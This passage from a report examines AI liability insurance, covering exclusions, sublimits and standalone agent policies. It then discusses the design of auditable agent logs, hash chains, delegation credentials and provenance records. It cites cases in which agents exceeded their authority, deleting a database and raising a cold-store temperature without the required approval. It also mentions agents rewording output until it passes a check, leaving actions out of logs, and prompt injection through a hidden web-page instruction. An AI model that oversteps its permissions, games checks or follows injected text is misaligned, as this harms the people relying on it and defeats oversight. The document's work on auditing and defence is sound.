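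Jeziorski (2026), a managing director at Founder Shield, is more pessimistic. *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* says that insurers have quietly added exclusions for "autonomous decision-making systems" and similar technology to cyber, E&O and general liability renewals. In one example, similar to the cold-store case, a faulty instruction makes a temperature control system overheat, and the new exclusions leave the company without cover. But Jeziorski names no insurer that has added such an exclusion to a cyber policy. Although Fenwick also advises policyholders to check their cover, it still considers cyber insurance the most stable source of protection for AI risks. The Reuters account is probably closer to general practice, though an individual renewal may contain the wording Jeziorski describes.

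Even the more favorable approach doesn't solve PocketOS's problem, because Davis's assurance applies only to conventional cyber incidents. An endorsement by the cyber insurer Coalition has a similar limit. Insurance Business' *Coalition boosts cyber policies with affirmative AI endorsement* reports that the endorsement recognizes AI as a possible cause of a security failure and extends payment fraud cover to requests made with deepfakes. If an agent deletes a database with a valid credential, the policyholder still has to show that security failed. Reuters also found some insurers discussing exclusions for costly decisions by agents working as designed, and for faults in one model that could harm many policyholders at once.

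Explicit cover for AI may also have a lower payout limit. The insurance broker Assured (2026), discussing a Financial Times report, names QBE and Beazley among the insurers that have introduced sublimits for certain AI risks, including "LLMjacking", the unauthorized use of a company's AI systems. A policyholder may be more certain about whether the insurer will pay, but able to claim less than under a policy that is silent on AI.

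### Insurance written for AI losses

Affirmative coverage names the AI losses it covers. Some insurers add it to existing policies. CFC (2026) announced explicit AI wording for seven of its policies in June, and *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that the insurer had added AI cover to its intellectual property policy by September. Other companies sell separate policies, which are more likely to cover harm that an agent causes without a security breach.

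Armilla (2026), which sells insurance on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's of London, offers limits of up to $25 million per organization. According to Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance*, the original policy paid when an AI product failed to perform as intended and someone claimed damages. The version announced in January 2026 also lists claims over an agent's incorrect decisions or improper use of tools, and damage that agents cause to other people's property. The supermarket chain's loss fits that description well, but PocketOS's own recovery costs fit less well because the agent cover is for claims by others.

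Armilla also sells its policy alongside cyber and technology E&O insurance from Chaucer, a specialist insurer. Chaucer covers breaches and technology failures, while Armilla covers harmful agent actions when no cyber event has occurred. If an incident involves both, rules agreed in advance divide the claim by type of harm. This should reduce arguments between the insurers about who pays, although someone still has to prove which failure caused which harm. The announcements describe the cover but list no exclusions, so a buyer would have to read the policy to check for any.

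Cowbell has designed a policy around AI agents that goes on sale to American businesses on 1 January 2027. An "AI Incident" triggers coverage, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). An incident can occur, with or without an attacker's involvement, when an AI tool goes beyond its authorized scope, acts without a required approval, or fails to stay within established controls. The policy can pay to investigate the incident, preserve evidence and recover operations. It can also cover money lost through unapproved transactions and outsiders' claims for physical damage caused by an "autonomous digital action".

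In the cold store case, coverage under this trigger may depend on whether a person had to approve each change. The chain had allowed its agent to change settings, so the insurer might say that the agent stayed within its authorized scope. But the builder had promised that a person would confirm each change, and nobody did. The chain would have a stronger claim that the agent acted without a required approval, and would need a record showing that the approval was required. PocketOS could more easily show that its agent exceeded its scope. Its customers' claims for lost bookings may not be covered, though, because the kinds of outside claim Insurance Journal lists are discrimination, copyright or trademark infringement, injury and physical damage.

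Older policy wording tends to focus on what an AI system produces. Testudo's planned policy, as described by Big "I", would cover physical damage from reliance on AI output or interaction with it. An insurer could question whether a warehouse "interacts" with an agent that resets its thermostat. Testudo insures companies that use other firms' generative AI, but not the developers and vendors of these systems.

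AIUC combines insurance with a technical standard and an independent audit in which testers try to make the agent fail. Such a policy could cover harm from, for example, a sales agent that exposes personal data or a finance assistant that misquotes tax information (Fortune, 2025). Munich Re's aiSure and AXA XL cover narrower risks. Reuters groups both with insurance for problems such as inaccurate output, models that perform below expectations, and intellectual property infringement. Cover for underperformance suits a model whose error rate rises above a promised level better than an agent that makes one disastrous tool call. AXA XL's extension covers, among other things, contaminated training data and the use of copyrighted material without permission (Insurtech Insights, *AXA XL Introduces New Cyber Coverage for Gen AI Risks*). Those problems mainly affect companies that train models, and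 neither occurred in the cold store or at PocketOS.

A large company that cannot buy suitable cover can put money into a captive, an insurance company it owns. Fenwick suggests using one to fill gaps that AI exclusions leave in other policies. The captive spreads the cost over time, but the company and its captive still bear the whole loss unless another insurer takes on part of it.

### What insurers and policyholders will dispute

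No paid or disputed insurance claim over an autonomous agent's action appears to be public as of early December 2026. Insurers rarely publish claims, so some may have been settled privately. In Gallagher's 2026 survey, about a fifth of insurance professionals said their clients had suffered losses or made claims because of AI. Just over half of those respondents reported full cover, 44% partial cover and 3% none. These figures do not separate losses caused by agents from deepfake fraud, which cyber and crime insurers cover more readily. On 2 December, *How rogue AI could trigger liability disputes for brokers* (Hughes, 2026) still described rogue agents in insurance broking as largely theoretical.

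Courts have given little guidance on the new exclusions either. McMullin told Insurance Journal that no leading case interprets them, and expects the first disputes to be over E&O and D&O policies. Under ordinary American insurance law, the policyholder has to prove that its loss fits the trigger, and the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. If the chain's records don't show whether an agent or an employee changed the temperature, its general liability insurer may struggle to prove that AI was involved. Under a policy written for AI, the same missing records would hurt the chain, because it would have to prove that the agent made the change.

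The wording of a claim can also affect coverage. Fenwick notes that coverage usually depends more on the legal nature of a claim than on the technology behind it. The supplier could sue the chain for carelessly raising the temperature in its cold store and never mention AI. In many states the insurer would then have to pay for the chain's defence, at least at first, because that duty depends largely on what the claimant alleges. The supplier has a reason to leave AI out, since an insured defendant is more likely to be able to pay. But when the facts come out, the insurer can still rely on the exclusion and refuse to pay the judgment.

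The chain's insurance application may also cause trouble. Halbreich warns in the interview with Zorz that statements about AI governance in an application can become warranties, which an insurer may later use to deny a claim. If the chain had written that a person confirms every change its agents make, the insurer could point to the failed confirmation step and argue that the statement was false. A more careful applicant would describe the control it had bought and give the date of its last test.

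### The $2.2 million bill

Suppose the chain's policy has a $250,000 deductible and the loss fits the trigger. The result then depends on how the policy treats AI.

| Terms of the policy | Insurer pays | Chain bears |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million limit, no special term for AI | $1.95 million | $250,000 |
| $1 million sublimit for AI losses | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Exclusion that applies to the agent | Nothing | $2.2 million |

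The first row could describe a general liability policy that doesn't mention AI, and the last row could describe the same policy after the insurer adds CG 40 47. Adding that form would save the insurer $1.95 million on this loss. A separate AI policy that covers damage to other people's property could pay some or all of that amount, but the chain would have to buy it before the accident.

The figures leave out lawyers' fees. General liability insurers usually pay defence costs on top of the limit, but under many E&O and cyber policies those costs reduce the limit. If the chain spent $300,000 defending the supplier's claim and that counted against the $1 million sublimit, $700,000 would remain for the bill, and the chain would bear $1.5 million.

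## Designing a log of the agent's actions

To claim under an AI policy, the supermarket chain has to prove that its agent raised the temperature in the cold store. It can do that only if some system recorded the change as it happened. The table lists the questions a court or claims adjuster is likely to ask and the action log fields needed to answer them. The examples are based on the cold-store case, with some invented details.

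| Question | Log fields | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What was done? | Time, tool called, full arguments (the values sent with the call), response | At 02:03 the agent set store 3 to 12°C; the warehouse system accepted |
| In what context? | Run number, step number, task, earlier attempts, blocked calls, approvals | Step 14 of a run to move a delivery; an earlier attempt had failed |
| Was it allowed? | Rule and version in force, permission relied on, approval reference or an explicit "none" | Rule: a person confirms each change. Approval: none |
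| Who was responsible? | Agent and version, account used, whoever started the run, any other agent that passed on the task | Ordering agent, started by the night schedule of the chain's buying team |
| Can the record be trusted? | Link to the previous entry, signature, who wrote the entry, where an outside copy is | Signed by the chain; the supplier's system holds its own entry |

An entry that reads "settings tool called, success" would not be enough to answer any of these questions properly. The arguments passed to the tool matter most, because a setting of 12°C would spoil food that keeps at 2°C.

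### Five dimensions of auditability

The five questions come from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which defines a system as auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to check its behaviour afterwards. In the paper's main example, a company's agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. A day later, the recipient points out that the email revealed details the company should have withheld. Each question corresponds to one dimension of auditability, and a log can do well on four and fail on the fifth.

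Action recoverability has two measures. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity is the share of the necessary fields that the log preserves for those actions. If an agent sent 100 emails and the log records 90, coverage is 90%. If the necessary fields are the time, tool, recipient and text, and each entry gives only the time and tool, fidelity is 50%. Such a log would be almost useless to the recipient's lawyer even if coverage were 100%.

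Lifecycle coverage means that the log records the stages of a run, including retries, approvals and handovers to other agents. For example, a policy check may block an agent's first draft of an email, and a person may approve the version the agent writes next. If the log contains only the final email, a reader can't distinguish this from a run in which nothing was blocked, or one in which the agent kept rewording the email until it passed the check. When a stage is missing from the log, a reader also can't tell whether it never happened or wasn't recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest that logs may need explicit markers at the start and end of each stage. For a tool call, the simplest version is one entry before the call and another after it, so that a crash in between leaves the first entry without a second.

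Policy checkability means the log contains enough information to decide whether an action complied with a stated rule. Responsibility attribution means the log identifies everyone in the chain behind the action. If one agent hands a task to another, which picks an outside add-on that calls a database, a log of only the database call identifies the last link in the chain but not whoever started the work. Evidence integrity, the fifth dimension, means the log is protected against tampering.

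The framework is more useful as a checklist than as a score. Each deployer must choose the cut-offs for its measures, and Nian and colleagues offer no guidance on how high to set them. They have also not yet measured all five dimensions on a single working system.

### What one missing field can do

Suppose a company requires a person to approve every email that contains customer data before the agent sends it. The log records the time, recipient, text and delivery of 10,000 such emails, but it has no field for approval, and no other system recorded approvals. Nobody can tell from these records whether any of the emails complied, and logging more emails in the same format would not help.

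Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Checking a rule against the record has three possible results: comply, violate, or undecidable. Let F be the set of fields needed to decide the rule, and let S be the set of all fields that survive for any step whose record could help, including separate approval steps. If any member of F is missing from S, the rule is undecidable. They define a decidable rule as one for which S contains all of F, so the proof is short. They concede that the result isn't deep, but it means that whoever designs the log's format decides, perhaps years before a dispute, which rules anyone will be able to check.

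A separate system can record the approval of an email, provided that its entry and the email's log entry share an identifier. The approval field should contain "none" when nobody approved the email, because an empty field could also mean that the software failed to record an approval.

The proposition is slightly too strict for litigation. If a rule requires both an approval and a recipient on an approved list, an email to someone off the list breaks the rule even if it was approved. A claimant can therefore sometimes prove a breach from an incomplete record, while a company needs every field to prove that it complied. Insurance like Cowbell's can pay when an agent acts without a required approval. In that case the policyholder is trying to prove the breach, and its claim could fail if the log has no approval field.

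All of this applies only to rules that a computer can check. Even with a perfect log, deciding whether an email "could identify the customer" takes judgment.

### How common the gaps are, and what recording costs in time

Nian and colleagues made two measurements with their own tools. For the first, they used a program called Agent Audit to scan the code of six well-known open-source agent projects without running it. The program reported 617 security findings and classed 269 as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model.

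These are security weaknesses, and the scan did not test whether the projects keep adequate logs. The argument is that a system that doesn't check what its tools receive is unlikely to produce reliable records of what they did. That inference is reasonable, but some of the 617 findings may be false positives. Only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When a later version scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it classified 615 of its 680 raw findings as likely false positives, mostly because it had flagged privileges that OpenClaw gives its extensions on purpose. Several of the six projects are research software, and the scan included no commercial product.

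The second measurement is more useful to a deployer. A program called Aegis sits between an agent and its tools, checks each call against the rules, and then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. It also writes a signed log entry. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so users are unlikely to notice the delay.

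Speed is therefore a poor reason not to record tool calls. Checking them, however, can create extra work. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks the researchers had selected, but it raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would trigger about 12 false alarms, and someone would have to deal with them. A deployer that wants only the evidence can record every call and limit blocking to dangerous ones, such as deletions and payments.

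### Hash chains and signatures

A log is weak evidence if its owner could have edited it. Nian and colleagues grade protection against editing from level 0, where anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed, to level 3, where records are signed. Append-only logs and hash chains fall in between.

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and changing one character produces a completely different one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

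| Entry | Contents | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01:58, agent reads temperature: 2°C | None | 3f9a |
| 2 | 02:03, agent sets temperature to 12°C | 3f9a | b71c |
| 3 | 02:04, warehouse system confirms | b71c | 08e5 |

Suppose someone at the supermarket later changes 12°C in entry 2 to 2°C. An investigator who recalculates the entry's fingerprint gets 55d0, not the stored b71c. If the forger replaces b71c with 55d0, the stored fingerprint of entry 3 is wrong, because the software calculated it from b71c. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every fingerprint from entry 2 to the end of the log.

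A forger who controls the whole log can do that, and the rewritten chain will look valid. The forgery is detectable only if someone else has kept the original final fingerprint, 08e5, as a checkpoint. The supermarket could send its latest fingerprint every hour to its insurer or an outside timestamp service without revealing what the entries contain.

A digital signature adds proof of who produced an entry. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key's holder signed exactly this text. An employee without the secret key cannot alter an entry and sign it again, but the supermarket can if it holds the key. A signed log therefore has a higher grade than a hash chain but is not always better. An unsigned chain with outside checkpoints gives more protection against an owner who wants to alter past entries than a log the owner signed itself.

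The log also has to be protected against tampering from the moment the agent starts running. If the supermarket signs its log the morning after the accident, the signature shows that nobody has changed the log since then, but not whether anyone changed it before.

### Why a verified log can still be incomplete

A hash chain and a signature protect the entries in a log, but neither can reveal an event that nobody recorded. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses "integrity" to mean that recorded entries are unaltered and "completeness" to mean that no events are missing. The chapter illustrates the difference with a hypothetical firm that says "a person approves every external email".

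That statement is too vague to check. Zhao argues that a checkable claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and how to reach a verdict. The firm's narrower claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March had prior permission from a person, and that the permission named the recipient and the attachment. The agent, a server that issues permissions, and a mail gateway that every external email must pass through each keep records.

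| Email | What the records contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| To a recipient the user approved | All three logs agree on recipient and attachment | Complied |
| To a press address | The agent's chat window logged a confirmation; the server's complete log has no permission | Broke the rule |
| Sent during an hour for which the server's log is lost | The agent's entry names no permission | Undecidable |
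| Delivered by the gateway but absent from the agent's log | The agent's signed log passes every check | Undecidable |

The press email disproves the firm's claim for the whole month. The agent may have sent the email missing from its log by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The signatures cannot help to distinguish between these explanations, but a gateway record of which software sent each message could have helped.

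Zhao derives three conditions for supporting a claim that every action followed a rule:

- A record that the agent and its operators do not write must be able to reveal any action that broke the rule.
- Where the rule requires approval, an independent record must show that a person approved this action with these arguments. A confirmation logged by the agent's own chat window proves only that the window registered a click.
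- Someone must test the log's completeness separately from its integrity.

The proofs all compare two possible histories. In one, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends an unapproved email and leaves it out of the log. The agent's log is identical in both histories and its signatures verify, so no method that reads only this log can reliably tell the two histories apart. Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into logs kept by the software that runs an agent. A hash chain over those logs detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

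The conditions are strict because Zhao's method must never return a wrong verdict. A civil court decides on the balance of probabilities, so it may accept a log as probably complete if the software is reliable and nobody had a reason to interfere. The reasoning still shows why the two sides of a lawsuit need different amounts of evidence. The cold-store supplier needs to prove only one unconfirmed change, while a deployer that has told its insurer that a person confirms every change needs records of every change, including some records that it did not write.

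Deployers often have such a second record without planning for it. Railway's servers received the request that deleted PocketOS's database, and the supplier's warehouse system received the new temperature. For actions inside its own network, a deployer can send the agent's calls through a gateway that the agent cannot alter. It should compare the two logs regularly, because a mismatch is much easier to explain within a day than a year later. It should also store the log where the agent cannot delete it. A log on the volume that PocketOS's agent erased would have been lost along with the backups.

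### The legal minimum in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These are systems for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and systems in products covered by the safety laws in its Annex I, such as medical devices. Software like Workday's would fall within Annex III if an employer used it in the EU. PocketOS's coding agent and the supermarket's ordering agent would probably not be high-risk.

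The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. For a hiring agent, it doesn't mention the arguments the agent passes to tools, approvals or tamper protection. A log that satisfies the article could therefore still lack the evidence needed to decide an applicant's claim.

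Article 19, as published by activemind.legal, requires the provider, usually the agent builder, to keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* puts the same duty on deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can override both duties, which cover only logs under the company's control. A deployer therefore need not keep traces held by its vendor, which is another reason to negotiate access to them.

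None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

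Standards for AI logs were still unfinished in late September 2026. Zhao lists an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, as a final draft and a European one, prEN 18229-1, as awaiting approval. A draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, specifies seven minimum fields for an audit record. These include the action requested but not its arguments, so a deployer that recorded only these fields would know that its agent changed a temperature but not the new value.

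### How long to keep the log, and how much of it

The time limit for bringing most legal claims is longer than six months. Anysphere's business customers have two years to bring state-law claims, and the EU's product liability directive generally gives an injured person three years from learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A deployer that deletes all its logs after six months could comply with the AI Act and still have no evidence when a claim arrives.

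Keeping everything can conflict with EU data protection law, which forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. An agent's log can contain customers' messages, employees' decisions and personal data from any file the agent opened. The privacy blog datenschutz-notizen treats the AI Act's six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules, but that baseline does not apply to agents that are not high-risk. Companies using those agents have to justify the retention period themselves, for example by the time limit for claims they could realistically face.

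Storing the facts of each action separately from its content eases the conflict. The time, tool, rule, approval and result take up little space and often contain little personal data. The text of an email or the contents of a file can go into separate storage, with only its fingerprint in the log. The deployer can later delete the text without breaking the hash chain, and if another party has kept a copy, the fingerprint will show whether it is genuine. Anyone can guess a short, predictable value, such as an email address, by calculating the fingerprints of likely values and looking for a match. Adding a random secret to each value before calculating its fingerprint prevents this.

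But once the text is gone, no one can apply a rule that depends on it. Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada depended on the chatbot's exact words. Nian and colleagues suggest selective recording, redaction and encryption, but say they have not established which methods preserve enough detail for an audit.

Storing a log usually costs far less than protecting it and having lawyers read it. If an agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day and the log keeps 200 kilobytes for each, including everything the model read, the log grows by 2 gigabytes a day, or 730 a year. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing a full year's log would cost about $15 a month. A thief who obtains the log gets the customers' data and possibly working credentials. The log should therefore record an identifier for each access token, never the token itself.

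Vendors may want to keep their part of the record private to protect trade secrets. A full trace may reveal an agent builder's standing instructions, which competitors would like to see, or what the supermarket pays its suppliers. The builder could keep the text of its instructions private and give the deployer a fingerprint of it after each run. If the builder later disclosed the text under a confidentiality order, the deployer could use the fingerprint to check that it was the same version. This works only if the builder has also promised to preserve the text.

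Most deployers could sensibly keep the facts of consequential actions until the time limit for likely claims has passed, and the content for a shorter period set by the type of data. Records of payments, deletions and messages to outsiders should be kept longest, while records of routine reads can be deleted sooner. The deployer also needs a way to stop a single run's records from being deleted as soon as anyone reports a loss.

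## Recording who authorized the agent and what it ran on

The log entry for the cold store records the permission the agent relied on when it raised the temperature. It doesn't show whether anyone at the supermarket chain had granted that permission, or what led the agent to use it. The first requires an authorization record and the second a provenance record, and the chain has to create both before anything goes wrong.

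### What a working key proves

Many access keys are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A host that receives a valid token learns only that the sender had it. The token used to delete PocketOS's database would have worked for Jer Crane, an employee or a thief, and nothing in it showed why PocketOS had created it.

Shared passwords are no better, because if five buyers and two agents all log in to the warehouse as "purchasing", the warehouse's records don't show which of them acted. The supplier may not care, since the account belonged to the chain either way, but the chain needs to know when it seeks a contribution from the agent builder or claims under an AI policy.

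### Delegation credentials

A delegation credential is a signed digital statement that a person or company allows a particular agent to do certain things. The table shows what one could have contained in the cold-store case.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Who grants it | The chain's head of logistics, signed in to her own account |
| To which agent | The ordering agent, identified by its public key |
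| For which acts | Read temperatures; order and reschedule deliveries |
| Up to what amount | $20,000 a week |
| Until when | 18:00 on 30 June |
| Passing it on | Allowed for rescheduling only |
| Revocation | The warehouse checks a list of cancelled credentials before each change |

Warehouse software that checked this credential would have refused to change the temperature. If it had accepted the command, the chain could have argued that the supplier deserved a larger share of the fault. The agent has to sign each request with the secret key that matches the public key, so someone who steals only the credential can't use it.

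When the ordering agent passes some of its work to a second agent, it signs a new credential that names the second agent, includes a fingerprint of the original credential and grants no more authority than the original did. The warehouse can then check each credential in the chain back to the head of logistics. This check doesn't enforce a limit on total spending. If the ordering agent has a $20,000 limit and authorizes five helpers to spend $5,000 each, every helper is within the limit but together they can spend $25,000, so some system has to keep a running total.

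Revoking an agent's permission takes effect immediately only if outside systems check for revocation each time the agent sends a command. Many instead accept a signed token until it expires. If tokens last 15 minutes and the chain cancels one at 02:00, the warehouse may still accept a command at 02:03. The record should show both when the chain revoked the permission and when the warehouse learned of it, because an outsider who does not know about the revocation may still be entitled to rely on the agent's apparent authority.

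Even a perfect chain of credentials shows only who was allowed to act. Tracing who caused an outcome when several agents were involved is a separate problem, which Nian and colleagues regard as largely unsolved.

### Payment mandates in Google's protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies delegation credentials to shopping. More than 60 companies, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, supported its launch in September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The launch version had separate mandates for the user's intent, the basket and the payment. Version 0.2, described in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent may buy and a Payment Mandate for what it may pay. Each mandate begins as an "open" set of limits and becomes "closed" when the agent applies it to one purchase.

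In the documentation's example, a user lets an agent buy one pair of gold trainers from one shop for up to $200 within an hour.

1. The agent drafts both open mandates. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code without a language model, displays them to the user, who approves them. The signed mandates include the agent's public key.
2. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs the checkout: the trainers at $199, with 30-day returns.
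3. The agent writes closed mandates for that checkout and signs them with its own key.
4. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against the user's limits and releases a payment token. The shop checks the items, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.
5. The shop and the processor each sign a receipt.

If the user is present at the end, they approve the closed mandates directly, so the agent does not need to sign. Each signature helps settle a different dispute.

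| Signature | Claim it helps to settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| On the open mandates | "I never allowed that item or that amount" | Whether the user read the limits |
| Shop's, on the checkout | "The price or returns policy was different" | Whether the goods match the description |
| Agent's, on the closed mandates | "Other software used my permission" | Why the agent chose this item |
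| Shop's, on its receipt | "The shop never accepted the order" | Whether the goods arrived |
| Processor's, on its receipt | "The payment never went through" | Whether the user owed the money |

The dispute over the agent that spent $5,000 on a laptop depends partly on which mandate contains the buyer's $500 limit. AP2 puts price limits in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the credential provider, the card network and the shop's processor. The shop receives the Checkout Mandate, for which AP2 defines limits only on merchants and items, so it could argue that it never saw the $500 limit. The buyer could reply that the shop's own processor had received it, or that the $5,000 model was not on the list of acceptable items. In any case, the credential provider should have refused to release the payment, and the mandates would help to show whose check had failed.

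In one version of the scheme, the user's wallet or bank app signs the open mandates. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs them after obtaining the user's consent, as in the documentation's sample mandates. The provider's signature proves that the provider vouched for the user's consent. That may satisfy a shop, but it is weak evidence in a dispute between the user and the provider.

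AP2 also relies on the agent's software not to use one open mandate for several purchases at once. Credential providers may reject overlapping purchases but do not have to, so a malfunctioning agent could use a single $500 permission to buy two laptops if no other party caught the overlap.

AP2's technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, does not cover how long anyone must keep the mandates, how a bank can obtain them or how one agent passes a mandate to another. The Payment Mandate contains only a fingerprint of the checkout, so a bank that wants to know what was in the basket has to get the Checkout Mandate from the shop or the agent. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes authentication standards, is taking over work on the specification and could fill these gaps.

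Signed records would still leave many ordinary disputes unresolved. If a laptop arrives broken, every signature can still be valid. As Stone (2026) notes in *ADRP*, a draft protocol for disputes between agents, a valid set of cryptographic proofs does not establish that the seller performed the contract.

### Vague limits and careless approvals

A signed limit is useful only if someone can check it. In one AP2 example, a user requests two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. Software can enforce the $1,000, but AP2 has no standard limit for closeness. The agent could turn the phrase into a list of acceptable seats, which the user would then have to read. If the agent leaves the phrase out of the mandate, the mandate will permit seats at the back.

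Precise numbers can be recorded in the wrong unit, too. AP2's documentation defines the maximum price of a purchase in cents, but its example of a total budget is 1000.00, apparently in dollars. Software that used cents for both would turn a $500 budget into $50,000, and the user's signature on the larger figure would still be valid.

A record that someone clicked "approve" does not show whether they understood what they were approving. A careless click may still bind the user to a purchase, but it is much weaker evidence that a company supervised its agent with reasonable care. The EU's AI Act requires people overseeing high-risk systems to be able to understand the systems' limitations and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Zhao points out that a log of confirmations does not prove that they met either requirement.

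The deployer can improve this evidence by recording what the screen displayed, when it appeared and when the person responded. If a manager approved 240 changes in 12 minutes, a claimant's lawyer will calculate that each approval took three seconds. A record with no refusals could mean that every request was sound or that nobody checked. Occasional test requests that a careful person should refuse would help show which is true. Zhao suggests asking for fewer approvals, each covering a defined batch of actions, because constant requests may encourage people to click without thinking.

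Approvals that the agent itself records are weaker still. The Internet Engineering Task Force's draft on agent identity, as quoted by Zhao, states that confirmations on a user's screen "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be linked to a permission from a separate authorization server. The draft also distinguishes permissions that a user approved from those an agent obtained on its own behalf, and the record needs to show which kind the agent used.

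Another danger is that the agent may write the description a person approves. A manager might agree to "adjust delivery settings" when the command was to set store 3 to 12°C. A trusted surface reduces this risk if it builds the description from the command itself and the log keeps both the description and the command.

### Agent identity and the standards bodies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working out how to apply existing identity standards to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) asks how to link an agent's actions to a person's authorization, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how to restrict an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. The last question is hard because a narrow permission may stop the agent from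 finishing its task, while a broad one repeats the problem with the PocketOS token.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses and plans a demonstration project. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued NIST's series of posts on agent identity in October. More general guidance is further along. In September, NIST finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). The guidelines advise federal agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). A deployer can apply that advice to its agents without waiting for an agent standard.

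The February paper focuses on agents inside a company's own systems and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. It therefore doesn't address the problem of a third party who may not know whose agent caused the harm.

### Tracing an agent to its deployer

An agent identifier is a number or signature that lets outsiders find out who is responsible for an agent. Some services already provide part of this. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its outgoing web requests, so a website can verify where they came from. The signature identifies OpenAI but not the customer who started the run, and a claimant might need a court order to get the customer's name. China's internet regulator has proposed a central registry where people could look up who developed an agent and how it is deployed.

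A permanent identifier raises a privacy concern because it would let websites link everything a person's agent does, including medical searches and purchases. A less intrusive scheme would give the agent a new identifier for each transaction and let only the issuer connect it to a deployer, under a legal process. The issuer would then have to keep a sensitive list of these connections for as long as people could bring claims.

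The other objection is that dishonest deployers will not take part. Someone who runs a downloaded model to commit fraud has no reason to register it. Websites could turn away unidentified agents, but an agent that controls an ordinary browser can be hard to tell from a person. A strict rule would also shut out hobbyists and small firms. AP2 partly avoids this problem by restricting what an agent can buy, whether or not anyone trusts it.

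Identifiers are therefore a poor defence against criminals, but they could still help with accidents. An honest company may not know that its agent has damaged a stranger's system, and it is more likely than a fraudster to have insurance or money to pay for the damage.

### Recording what the agent ran on

A provenance record documents the agent's state at the time of the run. Vendors replace models, builders rewrite instructions, and tools change, often without the deployer noticing.

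| Item | What to save | What it can help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version the vendor reports, not a name such as "latest" | Whether an update came before the failure |
| Instructions | The builder's and deployer's full text, or a fingerprint of any text the builder keeps private | Whether the agent had received the rule it broke |
| Settings | Randomness, length limits, automatic execution on or off | Whether someone had switched on a risky feature |
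| Tools | Each tool's version and the description the model read | Whether a misleading description led to the wrong call |
| Outside controls | The version of each approval step and access rule | Whether the promised confirmation step was in place |
| Outside content | A copy of each document and web page, with its source and the time | Whether something the agent read diverted it |

Zhao treats information about the model, tools and controls as the minimum needed to check whether a company deployed the agent it documented. Standard documentation may not cover all three. NIST's draft templates, which Zhao cites, cover only models and datasets and leave whole systems to future work. In the cold-store case, a complete description of the model would not show whether the builder's confirmation step was running that night.

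The deployer cannot collect all of this alone. It can save the model name that the vendor returns with each response, but only the vendor knows whether the software behind that name has changed. The deployer needs the vendor's dated record of changes, or at least a promise to announce them.

Outside content is the easiest item to lose. A web page or document can contain text written to divert an agent from its task, an attack known as prompt injection. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent it. Suppose that at 01:59 the ordering agent opened a haulier's delivery page containing a hidden instruction to raise the temperature in store 3. The attacker may have removed the text by morning. The web address in the log would then lead to a harmless page, and the agent's command would look like an unexplained error.

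A copy of the page could change who pays for the loss. The chain could use it to blame someone else, and a claimant might use it to argue that the builder should have kept outside text from triggering changes to equipment. If the same trick had made the agent release customer data, the copy might show that there was an attacker, which a cyber policy requires.

The copy has to be of the text the agent received. Websites can send different versions of a page to software and to people, so an employee's screenshot, or a public archive's copy from the same day, may lack the hidden instruction. Saving both the original page and the text extracted from it would show whether the instruction came from the site or from a fault in the agent's tools.

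## Investigating a loss after it has happened

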